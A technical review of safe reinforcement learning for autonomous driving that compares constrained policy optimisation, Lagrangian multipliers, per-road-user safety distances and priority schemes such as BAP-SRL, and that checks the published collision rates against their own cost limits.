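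*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wen, Duan and colleagues, 2020) applies CPO with these settings to a simulated intersection without traffic lights. One central policy sets the accelerations of three cars on fixed paths, and there are no pedestrians or cyclists. The policy earns 10 points for each car that gets through and 10 more when all of them do, and loses 1 point per step. Each collision adds 50 to the cost, and the limit on expected cost is 5, which without discounting allows an average of one collision in ten episodes. With discounting, a collision after 20 steps adds about 18, so the same limit allows about 28 collisions in a hundred episodes if each happens after 20 steps.

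A parallel version of constrained policy optimization (CPO) runs several learners at once, each with its own sample of driving. If a learner's sample permits no step that meets the cost limit, the program leaves that sample out of the policy update. It takes a cost-reducing step only when no sample permits a step that meets the limit. The policy reached the highest possible return, 0, after about 800 rounds of training, while ordinary CPO levelled off at −5 after 1,400.

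During training, the cost fell and then stayed around the limit, so the policy met the limit only approximately. Wen and colleagues did not test the finished policy separately. They consider a cost close to the limit desirable because a policy with a cost well below it could have crossed faster. They also conclude that their method guarantees the constraint during learning, but this is too strong because a cost that hovers around the limit sometimes exceeds it. In an easier lane-keeping task, both constrained methods stayed below their limit.

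For comparison, proximal policy optimisation without a constraint ended with a cost of 30 at the intersection, six times the limit. The reward they describe includes no collision penalty, though, so that policy had little reason to avoid collisions. A fairer comparison would have included one. (The abbreviation PCPO, which Wen and colleagues use, also stands for *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020). That is a different method, which first improves the reward and then moves to the nearest policy that meets the constraint.)

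### What an average limit permits

If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected cost is 0.01 per episode, the policy may collide on average once in a hundred episodes. If each episode is one turn and the car makes 20 turns a day, that is one collision every five days.

Discounting loosens the limit further. With a γ of 0.99, a crash 100 steps into the episode adds only 0.37 to the cost, so a limit of 0.01 permits an average of 2.7 such crashes per hundred episodes. Papers also state limits in different units. *TRC* (2023) limits the total discounted cost to d/(1 − γ), so d is the average cost allowed per step. With the same γ, a d of 0.0001 gives a limit of 0.01 on the total.

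An average can also hide a dangerous minority of situations. Suppose a pedestrian is present in 5% of training episodes. A policy that hits the pedestrian in one in five of those episodes and never collides otherwise has an average cost of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which meets the limit. The designer can prevent this by averaging over the pedestrian episodes alone. But that average can still hide rare, dangerous cases if most pedestrians are easy to see and a few step out from behind a parked van. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for comparing constrained methods in driving, warns that a limit averaged over whole trajectories "inevitably allows some unsafe roll-outs".

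The same can happen within a single episode. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can break a safety condition at particular steps and still keep its total cost below the threshold. If every step inside a safety distance adds 1 to the cost and the limit is 25, an ego vehicle that spends 25 steps just inside that distance has the same total cost as one that spends them almost touching the pedestrian.

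All these limits apply during training. In the basic Lagrangian method, the finished policy drives without the multipliers or the cost critic, and nothing in the car compares the cost with the limit. A shield, by contrast, checks each action as the car drives ("Limits enforced on every action"). Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* that limits on expected cost can still permit violations, especially early in training and when traffic differs from the training traffic. "Whether the constraints hold outside the training conditions" covers differences in traffic.

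### Limits for each situation

One fix is to require a low expected cost from every starting situation where that is achievable, instead of a low average over all of them. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) does this by replacing the single multiplier with a neural network that outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state s. In the example with the hidden minority, λ(s) could be large when a pedestrian is present and close to zero at an empty junction, so the car would be cautious only where needed.

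The multiplier also indicates how safe a state is. It is zero where the policy stays below the limit, and positive but finite where the policy is exactly at the limit. Where no policy could meet the limit, for instance because the car is already too close to stop, the multiplier grows without bound, so programmers have to set a value above which it counts as infinite.

Fischer, Steiner and colleagues trained such a controller on a simulated three-lane motorway in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025, first presented in 2023). By the end of training it failed less than half as often as an unconstrained one. Even so, 31% of its test episodes in light traffic and 54% in dense traffic ended in a collision or with the car off the road. When a conventional planner used the learned policy's trajectory as a starting point, the failure rates fell to 22% and 35%. These rates are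 still high for a road without pedestrians, cyclists or crossing traffic, although the episodes were long (up to 400 steps).

It isn't clear that the extra network is worth having. *EigenSafe* (2025) says that in theory the multiplier should depend on state and action, but reports that a single number grew large enough in training to enforce the constraints. The *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* paper favours state-dependent multipliers but warns that a multiplier network can amplify the oscillations described above.

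*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a single multiplier with a state-dependent one at intersections, using both methods as baselines for its own. With the single multiplier, 12.4% of test episodes ended in a collision or other serious violation, compared with 13.6% for the state-dependent one. The state-dependent version also ran out of time more often, in 22.1% of episodes compared with 13.1%. Its multiplier's learning rate was a tenth of the single multiplier's, so better settings might have changed the result.

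Both baselines had a cost limit of 0.2, and the one with the single multiplier probably exceeded it. Each collision or road departure adds 5 to the cost. If all of that baseline's violations were of these two kinds, its violation rate of 0.124 alone would contribute 0.124 × 5 = 0.62 per episode before discounting, about three times the limit. Discounting would reduce this to 0.2 only if the failures typically came more than 11 seconds into the episode. Li and colleagues list violation rates but not costs among their measures, so readers can't check this directly.

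*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) similarly extends CPO, aiming to keep every state within its limit with high probability. Errors in the method's approximations can produce an update that breaks the limit, so the algorithm shortens each update until the constraint appears to hold.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

Another fix is to limit the average cost of the worst few per cent of outcomes, called the **conditional value at risk**. Suppose one policy passes every pedestrian slightly too close and has a cost of 1 in each episode. Another keeps well clear in 95 episodes out of 100, at zero cost, and has a cost of 20 in the other five. Both have an average cost of 1. But in the worst 5% of episodes, the first policy averages 1 and the second averages 20, so a limit of 2 would allow only the first. *TRC* combines this kind of limit with the restricted policy steps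 of CPO.

A tail limit adds little when the cost only records whether a collision happened. If 1% of episodes end in a collision, the worst 5% have an average cost of 0.2. Limiting that average to 0.01 allows one collision in 2,000 episodes, which the designer could have required directly by limiting expected cost to 0.0005. Tail limits are useful when the cost also reflects severity, such as impact speed or how close a near miss was.

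Li and colleagues use the tail of the predicted rewards in their own controller, which has no cost limit. Five critic networks each predict the range of total rewards an action might lead to, and the policy maximises the average of the worst 25% of that range. Because there is no limit to meet, the only evidence on safety is how often the finished policy fails.

The tests were run in simulation at intersections without traffic lights, where every other participant was a vehicle. Without a run-time filter, an ensemble controller had a violation rate of 15.2% without the tail objective and 10.1% with it. In denser traffic with unprotected left turns, the rates were 28.5% and 15.5%. The improvement is substantial, but a controller that fails in one of ten crossings is far from usable. Adding a run-time filter reduced the rate in ordinary traffic to between 4.5% and 5.8%, depending on the type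 of filter.

The designer still has to choose how much of the tail to use. Li and colleagues tried values from the worst 10% to the full range. With only the worst 10%, the policy treated ordinary traffic as hazardous and froze, while using the full range, which is the ordinary average, led to more violations. They chose 25% as a compromise.

### When the cost estimate is wrong

All these methods depend on a cost critic, and a policy trained to minimise predicted cost will favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case from simulated robot tasks. The true cost had to be between 0 and 100, but the critic's prediction drifted to about −800, and the policy's reward collapsed. Preventing the critic from predicting negative costs solved the problem.

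A common safeguard is to train two cost critics and use the higher prediction. If their errors are independent, normally distributed and of the same typical size, the higher prediction overestimates the cost by a little over half that size on average. This gives the policy a safety margin that shrinks as the critics improve. The safeguard doesn't help if both critics make the same mistake, for example because their training data didn't include a cyclist riding on the wrong side of the road. Li and colleagues train five critics on different parts of the data and use disagreement between them as a sign that a situation is unfamiliar.

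*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-critic safeguard to a simulated four-lane intersection without traffic lights, again with vehicles only. At each step, the program projects the ego vehicle and the surrounding cars forward, with their outlines enlarged by 20 to 50%. It adds to the cost whenever two outlines overlap, and adds more the faster the ego vehicle is going. The limit on the total predicted cost is 0.05.

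The multiplier responds only to costs above the limit, so a safe situation can't offset a dangerous one as it can in a plain average. As the formula is written, however, the multiplier can rise but never fall. The controller also keeps using the cost critics after training. If the predicted cost of an action exceeds 0.05, the program adjusts the action in up to 50 small steps. If the predicted cost is still above 0.05, the car carries out the action anyway, so the limit is only approximate even at run time.

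The table shows how often test episodes ended in a collision or with the car off the road. Soft actor-critic is a standard learning algorithm, and the attention network helps the policy identify the relevant vehicles.

| Controller | Left turn | Average of left, straight and right |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 38.4% | 25.9% |
| Soft actor-critic, no constraint | 20.4% | 15.2% |
| Soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier | 17.4% | 12.6% |
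| Constraint and action correction, no attention network | 13.2% | 7.6% |
| Attention network, no constraint | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| Full controller | 2.8% | 1.6% |

A Lagrange multiplier alone reduced the average only from 15.2% to 12.6%. The attention network reduced it by much more without any constraint, which suggests that many collisions happened because the policy represented the traffic poorly. Adding the constraint and action correction then removed more than half of the remaining failures.

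CPO did worse here than soft actor-critic, which has no constraint, but the constraint may not be the reason. CPO learns from each batch of driving once and then discards it, whereas soft actor-critic reuses old experience. Proximal policy optimisation, which also discards its batches, failed in 20.9% of episodes.

Leng and colleagues report these failure rates but don't compare the measured cost with the limit of 0.05, so readers can't tell whether the controller met the limit during or after training. The low failure rate doesn't show that it did, because the limit applies to predicted overlaps, not actual collisions.

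### Choosing the limit

None of the three intersection studies explains its choice of limit. Wen and colleagues set it at 5, Leng and colleagues at 0.05, and Li and colleagues at 0.2 for their baselines. Each study defines its cost differently, so the numbers aren't comparable.

In principle, a limit is much easier to interpret than a penalty. A safety engineer or regulator can understand "at most one collision in 10,000 crossings" on its own, but would need to know the rest of the reward to interpret "200 points per collision". A limit also keeps its meaning when the designer changes the reward, because the multiplier adjusts until the collision rate is back at the limit.

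An engineer could therefore work backwards from an acceptable crash rate. One collision in 50 years for a car that makes 20 turns a day is one in 365,000 turns, a limit of about 0.0000027. But training can't enforce a limit this low. Once the policy was near the limit, a training run of about 10,000 crossings, like that of Lian and colleagues, would probably contain no collisions, and the multiplier would drift down. Confirming the rate afterwards with 95% confidence would also take about 1.1 million test crossings without a collision.

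Designers often limit something more frequent than collisions, such as predicted overlaps or steps with a short time to collision, because the program can measure these in every batch. But an engineer can't tell from the definition alone how many collisions correspond to a predicted cost of 0.05. The engineer has to train policies at several limits, measure how often each one collides and how long it takes to cross, and choose from the results, which in practice is similar to tuning a penalty.

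Setting the limit on expected collisions to zero doesn't avoid the choice of how much risk to accept. The Lagrange multiplier then rises after every collision and never falls, and in the end the safest policy is to stay at the stop line, because a parked car meets any limit on collisions.

The training procedure needs tuning as well. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* uses Lagrangian baselines for two families of robot tasks, with the same cost limit of 25 but different settings for almost everything else. The multiplier's learning rate is ten times higher in one family. One program updates the multiplier after each episode using that episode's cost, while the other averages over ten episodes and keeps the multiplier fixed for the first 100,000 steps. Both cap the multiplier at 100, so if a task needed a larger penalty, the policy would keep exceeding its limit.

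With separate costs for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, the designer has to choose a limit for each, and lowering one cost can raise another ("Separate distances and priorities for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles").

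## Separate distances and priorities for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles

The simplest way to treat participants differently is to keep a different distance from each type. Distances don't determine what the ego vehicle should do when avoiding one participant brings it closer to another, so some researchers also give each type a priority. Most planners do neither, and according to Lian and colleagues, they usually consider a single safety constraint or treat all constraints equally.

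### A minimum distance for each type

Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Decision and Control at Multi-Lane Intersections with Mixed Traffic Flow*, cover the outline of each road user with circles, two for a vehicle or bicycle and one for a pedestrian. Checking whether circles overlap takes little computation, because it only requires their radii and the distance between their centres. The ego vehicle also has two circles, so the program checks four distances for each vehicle or bicycle and two for each pedestrian. The minimum distance between centres is the radius of the ego vehicle's circles plus the radius of the other road user's.

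Radii based only on body size give the pedestrian the least room. For the body sizes in the table in "Why one rule does not fit all three", the smallest circles that cover a car, a bicycle and a pedestrian have radii of about 1.6, 0.6 and 0.3 metres.

Ren and colleagues, a group that shares members with the previous one, reversed this order to give vulnerable road users the highest protection priority. Their radii are 1.75 metres for vehicles (including the ego vehicle), 2.0 metres for bicycles and 2.2 metres for pedestrians. The first two rows of the table come from their paper. The rest is arithmetic that assumes the ego vehicle is as wide as the other cars.

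| In metres | Vehicle | Bicycle | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of the circles | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Half the width of the body | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Margin around the body | 0.75 | 1.76 | 1.96 |
| Minimum distance between centres | 3.50 | 3.75 | 3.95 |
| Gap beside the ego vehicle | 1.50 | 2.51 | 2.71 |

The minimum distances differ by at most 45 centimetres, but the difference in protection is greater than this suggests. A car's body fills much of its circle, while nearly all of a pedestrian's circle is margin, leaving the pedestrian with 2.6 times the car's margin.

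(The margins assume that each circle's centre lies half of length minus width from the middle of the body. The paper prints a plus sign, presumably by mistake, since that would put the centres a metre beyond a car's bumpers and leave the middle of the car uncovered.)

Ren and colleagues don't explain how they chose the radii, but the 2021 distances are generous by the standards of two recent papers. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), which tests how driving systems respond to pedestrians, represents a standing adult as a disc with a radius of 0.4 metres and sets the outer edge of personal space at 1 metre of clearance. Measured the same way, the 2021 constraint keeps the car about 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (2026) tested its controller on 60 recorded encounters with cyclists and counted a collision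 whenever the car came within 1 metre.

The required distances may even be too large for cyclists. The bicycle lanes in the simulated intersection are 2.0 metres wide. If one lies next to a 3.75-metre car lane, and the car and the cyclist each keep to the middle of their lanes, their centres are only 2.88 metres apart, nearly 0.9 metres less than the constraint requires. The ego vehicle would then be penalised for passing a cyclist who is riding correctly. Two cars in adjacent lanes meet their constraint with 25 centimetres to spare.

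A fixed distance also applies regardless of how fast the ego vehicle passes. Suppose a pedestrian 2.71 metres to the side of the car's path steps out at 1.4 metres per second and reaches the path after 1.9 seconds. If the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared as soon as she steps out, it will have been stationary for a second by then if it was travelling at 10 km/h, but will still be moving at 9 km/h if it was travelling at 30 km/h.

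Speed does matter indirectly, because the constraint applies to all 25 predicted steps, not only the present one. If a car is going too fast to stop for somebody already on the crossing, it breaks the constraint in the prediction, and training discourages this. At a braking rate of 3 metres per second squared, the 2.5-second prediction reveals a stationary pedestrian early enough for the car to stop from any speed below 54 km/h. But the prediction model that Jiang and colleagues describe has the same weakness as time to collision, because it assumes that a pedestrian waiting at the kerb will stay there for all 25 steps.

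### How training uses the distances

All of these distances are soft constraints during training. When the ego vehicle comes closer than a required distance, the program squares the shortfall in metres, multiplies it by a factor ρ and adds the result to the penalties for leaving the planned path. The factor starts at 1 and grows as training goes on.

Squaring makes small violations very cheap. At ρ = 1, a shortfall of 1 metre adds 1 point and a shortfall of 10 centimetres adds 0.01. Suppose the planned path passes a pedestrian 1 metre too close. Ren and colleagues penalise a deviation from the path by 0.8 points per square metre, so if the policy deviates by x metres, the total is

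0.8x² + ρ(1 − x)²

The best compromise leaves a shortfall of 0.8 / (ρ + 0.8) metres, which is 44 centimetres when ρ is 1 and 8 millimetres when ρ is 100. The shortfall shrinks as ρ grows but never reaches zero.

The published settings must be incomplete, however. They multiply ρ by 1.1 every 100 iterations, and training runs for 200,000 iterations. After those 2,000 increases, ρ would be about 10⁸², far too large for the number format that neural networks normally use, and staying on the path would have stopped mattering long before then. The program presumably capped ρ at a value not given in the paper.

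All participant types share the same ρ, so a shortfall of half a metre adds the same penalty for a truck as for a child. Type affects the penalty only through the radius. Since the penalty starts further from a pedestrian's body, it has grown larger by the time of contact. If the ego vehicle touches another car side by side, the shortfall is 1.50 metres and the penalty from one pair of circles is 2.25ρ. For a cyclist it is 6.3ρ and for a pedestrian 7.3ρ. Contact with a pedestrian therefore adds about three times the penalty of contact with a car, although nobody set that ratio explicitly.

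*Integrated Decision and Control* (2021), which introduced the framework, proves that the method converges to the best policy that meets the constraints. The proof assumes that ρ grows without bound and that training comes ever closer to the best solution for each ρ. In practice, according to the paper, the method gives "no strict safety guarantee". Training checks the constraints only in the situations it samples, while a real intersection can produce infinitely many, and a finite network can't represent the ideal policy exactly. Jiang and colleagues also concede that their policy can't guarantee that every action is safe. Both papers therefore add a shield, described in "Limits enforced on every action".

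Guan, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Decision and Control for High-Level Automated Vehicles by Mixed Policy Gradient*, penalise the absolute value of the expected violation instead of its square, and again increase the factor during training. In the example above, if the violation is the shortfall in metres, the best compromise would have no shortfall once the factor exceeded 1.6, because the penalty is as large for the last centimetre as for the first.

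Guan and colleagues also tested their controller in a real self-driving vehicle at a signalised intersection with ordinary mixed traffic, and they report that it drove safely and efficiently. This demonstration shows that the controller can run on a car, but not how often it crashes.

The evidence for the type-specific distances is weak. In 100 simulated crossings, Ren and colleagues' controller had 1 collision, compared with 2 for a rule-based driver that came with the simulator. These counts, which also include leaving the intersection area, are far too small to show a difference. A second learned controller, which took in only a fixed number of the nearest participants, had 8 collisions. But the two learned controllers differed only in how they represented the traffic, so comparing them doesn't test the distances. The researchers also don't report which types of participant the ego vehicle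 hit. A direct test would be to train another policy with a distance of 1.75 metres for all participants and count collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles separately.

### When protecting one participant endangers another

Suppose the ego vehicle has another car a metre behind it when a cyclist rides out in front. Braking hard protects the cyclist but makes a rear-end collision more likely. Setting a separate distance for each type of road user doesn't determine which risk the controller should accept.

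The same dilemma can appear in training. The **gradient** of a cost lists, for each weight in the policy network, how much the cost would rise if that weight increased slightly. The program changes the weights in the opposite direction to lower the cost. If one change in the weights would lower the cyclist cost by 4 points and raise the rear-end cost by 4 points, the two effects cancel, and the policy stays as it is even though both dangers are serious. This is called gradient conflict or gradient cancellation.

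The usual measure of conflict is the cosine similarity between two gradients:

sim(g₁, g₂) = g₁·g₂ / (|g₁| |g₂|)

The cosine similarity between two constraints' gradients is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Lian and colleagues tracked it while training a plain Lagrangian controller and found that it was often negative for some pairs of constraints.

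Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call two constraints conflicting when their similarity is below a chosen negative threshold, and redundant when it is above a chosen positive one. In their driving example, staying in the lane and avoiding a car in the next lane are redundant because both require the same steering, while staying in the lane conflicts with maintaining a minimum speed. Redundant constraints make the policy too cautious because they in effect penalize it twice for the same mistake.

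Cancellation isn't necessarily a fault, because the weighted gradients of two costs have to balance at the best compromise between them. Otherwise, a further change would still improve the total. Yao and colleagues accept that averaging the gradients should in principle lead to the best policy, but they worry that a policy can get stuck on the way there. If the weights are wrong, for example because a dented bumper counts as much as a cyclist's life, the policy settles on the wrong compromise even when training goes smoothly.

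There are several ways to combine the gradients:

- The plain Lagrangian method adds them all, each multiplied by its Lagrange multiplier.
- A variant of an algorithm called CRPO picks one constraint at random for each update.
- The min-max method uses only the constraint that the policy currently exceeds by most.
- GradS, the method that Yao and colleagues propose, puts the constraints in random order and goes through them, dropping any that conflicts with or duplicates one it has already kept. It then picks one of the remaining constraints at random and scales its gradient by the share of constraints that it kept.

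None of the four depends on who is at risk. If the only constraints are for the cyclist and the tailgating car, and they conflict, GradS keeps whichever comes first in the random order, so it drops the cyclist's constraint in half of its updates. The random choice may help a policy get unstuck, but over many updates two exactly opposed gradients still average out to zero.

Other methods change the gradients themselves. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) describes one called PCGrad, which removes the part of each gradient that works against another. If two gradients are exactly opposed, it removes both entirely. The paper's own method addresses conflict between reward and risk, with a proof that every update made when the two conflict improves both. The proof assumes exact gradients, but in practice a program has to estimate them from a limited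 sample of driving.

Sometimes no policy can meet all the limits. If cyclists ride out unpredictably and a car always follows a metre behind, there may be no way to keep collisions with cyclists and collisions with the following car both below 0.2%. Yao and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that a policy meeting all the limits exists. If none does, each multiplier keeps rising in proportion to how far the policy exceeds the corresponding limit. With equal limits, the method therefore penalises the most frequent kind of collision most heavily, even though it may not be the most harmful.

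### How BAP-SRL sets priorities

*BAP-SRL* addresses this by giving the cyclist a head start. The name stands for Bayesian adaptive priority safe reinforcement learning. Lian and colleagues built it on the Lagrangian method and changed how much each cost counts in each update:

1. The program distinguishes three hazards: a vulnerable road user, a vehicle alongside and a vehicle behind. Each hazard has a cost of 50 for a collision and a smaller cost for coming dangerously close. Each cost has its own critic, limit and multiplier λ.
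2. Each hazard has a **static priority** ρ (unrelated to the penalty factor above). It is 0 for the vulnerable road user, −1.5 for the side vehicle and −2.0 for the rear vehicle.
3. For every action in the batch, the program works out the current evidence of danger Δ. This is mainly the cost advantage, the critic's estimate of how much more cost the action will lead to than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation.
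4. It combines these numbers into a weight between 0 and 1:

w = sigmoid(ln λ + ρ + 3Δ), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

5. It scores the action by its reward advantage minus w × λ × cost advantage for each cost, and updates the policy accordingly.

Lian and colleagues interpret w as the probability that a constraint is critical at that moment. They treat the multiplier and the static priority as the prior belief, and Δ as the evidence that updates it. But they define both by formula and don't estimate any probabilities from data, so w is better understood as an adjustable weight.

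The following weights apply when there is no current evidence of danger (Δ = 0). They follow from the formula and the published settings.

| Multiplier λ | Vulnerable road user | Side vehicle | Rear vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The vulnerable road user counts about four times as much as the rear vehicle at a multiplier of 1, but the three count nearly equally at 100. The static priorities therefore matter most early in training and less as the multipliers grow.

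Evidence of danger can also override them. An action that raises the probability of a collision by 1 percentage point adds 0.5 to the expected cost, since a collision costs 50. This adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the sum inside the sigmoid, exactly the side vehicle's handicap. In other words, when the multipliers are equal, the vulnerable road user's head start is worth 1 percentage point of collision risk from the side vehicle, or 1.3 points from the rear vehicle. (This assumes that the program doesn't rescale the advantages.)

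In the dilemma with the tailgating car, suppose that braking lowers the risk of hitting the cyclist by 0.8 percentage points and raises the risk of a rear-end collision by the same amount. Keeping going does the reverse. Each change is then worth 0.4 points of expected cost. With both multipliers at 1, the costs alter the score of each action as follows:

| | Brake | Keep going |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Lagrangian method | 0 | 0 |
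| BAP-SRL with both priorities at 0 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| BAP-SRL as published | −0.03 | −0.29 |

The plain method favors neither action. With equal priorities, BAP-SRL also favors neither, but it discourages both because the sigmoid gives a rising cost more weight (0.77) than a falling one (0.23). Only the static priorities make braking the better choice.

Like the multipliers in the basic Lagrangian method, these priorities play no part once training is over.

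### Collisions in the simulated intersection

Lian and colleagues tested the method in CARLA at one intersection with traffic lights, where the ego vehicle turns left, turns right or goes straight. They staged three hazards at once: the cyclist who runs the red light, a car that follows 1 metre behind, and a car alongside that may change lanes. This combination is much more dangerous than ordinary traffic, so the collision rates are useful only for comparing methods.

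| Method | Cyclist | Side vehicle | Rear vehicle | All collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation, no constraint | 36% | 8% | 0% | 44% |
| CPO | 21.4% | 8.6% | 4.3% | 34.3% |
| Plain Lagrangian | 16% | 1% | 6% | 23% |
| Lagrangian, min-max | 11.1% | 13.1% | 2.0% | 26.3% |
| Lagrangian, random choice (CRPO) | 9% | 6.5% | 1% | 16.5% |
| Lagrangian, GradS | 30% | 16% | 0% | 46% |
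| BAP-SRL | 2% | 4% | 3% | 9% |

BAP-SRL had the fewest collisions, and its greatest improvement was for the cyclist. The unconstrained policy was never hit from behind but collided with the cyclist in 36% of episodes, perhaps because it seldom braked hard. The plain Lagrangian method hit the cyclist in 16% of episodes and had a rear-end collision in 6%, as one would expect if avoiding the cyclist conflicts with avoiding rear-end collisions. But random choice reduced cyclist collisions to 9% with only 1% from behind, so the conflict isn't absolute.

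BAP-SRL had more collisions with the side vehicle than the plain Lagrangian method (4% against 1%) but fewer with the rear vehicle (3% against 6%). The increase in side-vehicle collisions, from one episode to four, is too small to mean much. If the increase is real, it would be an expected trade-off of giving the cyclist priority.

GradS came last, slightly behind the controller with no constraints. Yao and colleagues had reported that it improved both safety and reward, but they tested it on simulated robots that follow a circle or drive to a goal. Either the method doesn't work well at this intersection or its thresholds needed different settings.

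There were few test episodes. The paper reports 100, but a collision rate of 16.5% is impossible with 100 episodes. It fits 33 collisions in 200, while CPO's figures fit 24 in 70. For BAP-SRL, 9 collisions in 100 episodes are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 16%. Two equally good policies would differ as much as BAP-SRL and the plain Lagrangian method about one time in a hundred, so BAP-SRL's improvement over that method is probably real. A gap as large as the one between BAP-SRL and random choice would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. These estimates ignore variation between training runs of the same method.

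The benefit also depends on the manoeuvre. BAP-SRL succeeded in 91.7% of right turns, against 65.8% for the plain Lagrangian method, and in 90.0% of attempts to go straight, against 77.8%. In left turns, the two methods performed about equally (91.7% and 92.3%).

### Which part of the method helps

Lian and colleagues trained further controllers with parts of the method removed. Without the prior, the weights depended only on current evidence, and collisions rose from 9% to 23%, the same as for the plain Lagrangian method. Without the evidence, collisions rose to 18% and the average reward fell from 68 to 20. The researchers think this controller became too cautious to use safe gaps. That may explain the low reward, but the controller also crashed twice as often as the one trained with the full method.

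In the most relevant test, removing the differences in static priority doubled total collisions from 9% to 18% and raised collisions with the cyclist from 2% to 9%. The success rate in right turns fell from 91.7% to 69.7%. Lian and colleagues conclude that the priorities help the policy choose when constraints conflict.

However, a simpler explanation may be that the policy hit more cyclists because cyclist collisions counted for less in training, not because the three hazards ranked equally. They made the priorities equal by setting all three to −2.0, which lowers the cyclist's weight from 0.50 to 0.12 at a multiplier of 1 and leaves the rear vehicle's weight unchanged. Setting all three to 0 would have separated the two explanations, because the cyclist would have kept its full weight. As in the main comparison, the samples are small, and chance would produce a difference at least as large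 as the one between 9% and 18% about one time in ten.

The test also covers only one kind of vulnerable road user, since the staged hazard is always a cyclist. The state can represent pedestrians, but the method has no separate priority for them. Vehicle priorities depend on the vehicle's position, not its type, so a truck alongside gets the same −1.5 as a small car.

### Whether the policy met its own limits

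Each collision adds 50 to the cost, and the limit on the average collision cost is 0.1 for each hazard. Without discounting, this allows a collision with each hazard in 0.1 / 50 = 0.2% of episodes. The trained policy hit the cyclist in 2% of test episodes, the rear vehicle in 3% and the side vehicle in 4%. By this arithmetic, which is not in the paper, those rates are 10, 15 and 20 times the limit.

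Discounting could narrow the gap, but the paper's rule for updating the multipliers uses the cost of an episode, apparently undiscounted. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. At a true rate of 0.2%, two or more cyclist collisions in 100 episodes would occur less than 2% of the time, and four collisions with the side vehicle would almost never occur.

The policy may have needed more training. The multipliers start at 0.001, and the program updates them only 20 times, once after each training round. Each update adds 0.035 times the excess over the limit. If the policy hits the cyclist in 20% of a round's episodes, the multiplier rises by 0.035 × (10 − 0.1), or about 0.35. Even if that happened in every round, the multiplier would reach only about 7. At the final collision rate of 2%, it rises by only 0.03 per round. So the multipliers were probably still rising when training stopped.

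The static priorities have a strong effect here because the policy is far from meeting its limits, and the priorities determine which limits it exceeds by least. If training continued until the policy met every limit, the multipliers would largely make up for any difference in priority, and the limits would determine how well each road user was protected. The priorities are useful if no policy can meet all the limits at this intersection. Otherwise, longer training or a faster update might protect the cyclist just as well.

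The limits on the costs for dangerous proximity, listed as 100, 20 and 20, are also puzzling. If they follow the same order as the static priorities, the vulnerable road user has the loosest limit, five times that of the vehicles, and the paper gives no reason for this. The looser limit may make little practical difference, because the harm formula behind this cost assigns a light cyclist a low value ("Weighing participants by expected harm"), and a cost that never reaches its limit leaves its multiplier at zero. In that case, the cyclist's protection comes almost entirely from the collision cost and the ordinary reward.

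The method also responds less strongly to sudden danger because it compares the cost of a single step with a limit set for a whole episode. Besides the critic's estimate, the evidence Δ includes the amount by which the current step's cost exceeds this limit. The proximity cost of a single step will seldom exceed 20, let alone 100, so this part of the evidence contributes little before a collision. Until then, the response depends almost entirely on how well the critics predict danger.

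### Ranking constraints instead of weighting them

A controller can violate even a heavily weighted constraint if it gains more elsewhere. Some researchers therefore rank their constraints, so that the controller satisfies a lower-ranked one only as far as it can without violating a higher-ranked one.

*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) applies this to pedestrians. Its network learns by imitating an expert controller, not by trial and error. One constraint limits acceleration, including braking, and another requires the car to brake for a visible pedestrian. If the car detects the pedestrian late, it can't satisfy both. With the pedestrian constraint ranked higher, the trained network had no collisions and broke the acceleration limit as little as possible.

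That ranking is easy to defend, because the lower constraint only protects comfort. Ranking one road user strictly above another is harder to defend. If pedestrian risk always came first, the ego vehicle would have to accept a near-certain rear-end collision to reduce the risk to a pedestrian from one in a million to zero. Combining the ranking with a limit avoids this, because the controller moves on to the next constraint once the pedestrian risk is below its limit. But then the designer is again choosing an acceptable risk for each type of road user.

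Rankings in recent driving research mostly put all road users on the same level. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) trains a controller for intersections without traffic lights and ranks avoiding collisions and staying on the road first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, sorts traffic rules into groups and lets users reorder the groups for different situations. It can also learn an order from people's judgements of recorded trajectories by repeatedly swapping groups until the ranking matches those judgements as closely as possible. The paper presents its own orderings only as reference baselines, because the right order depends on the situation.

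### Settings by type outside the constraints

Giving each constraint its own limit and multiplier also works outside driving. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) uses three such pairs for a mobile robot that follows a person through a crowd, so its designers can adjust each behaviour by changing its limit. A car could use separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles in the same way, as a natural alternative to BAP-SRL's priorities.

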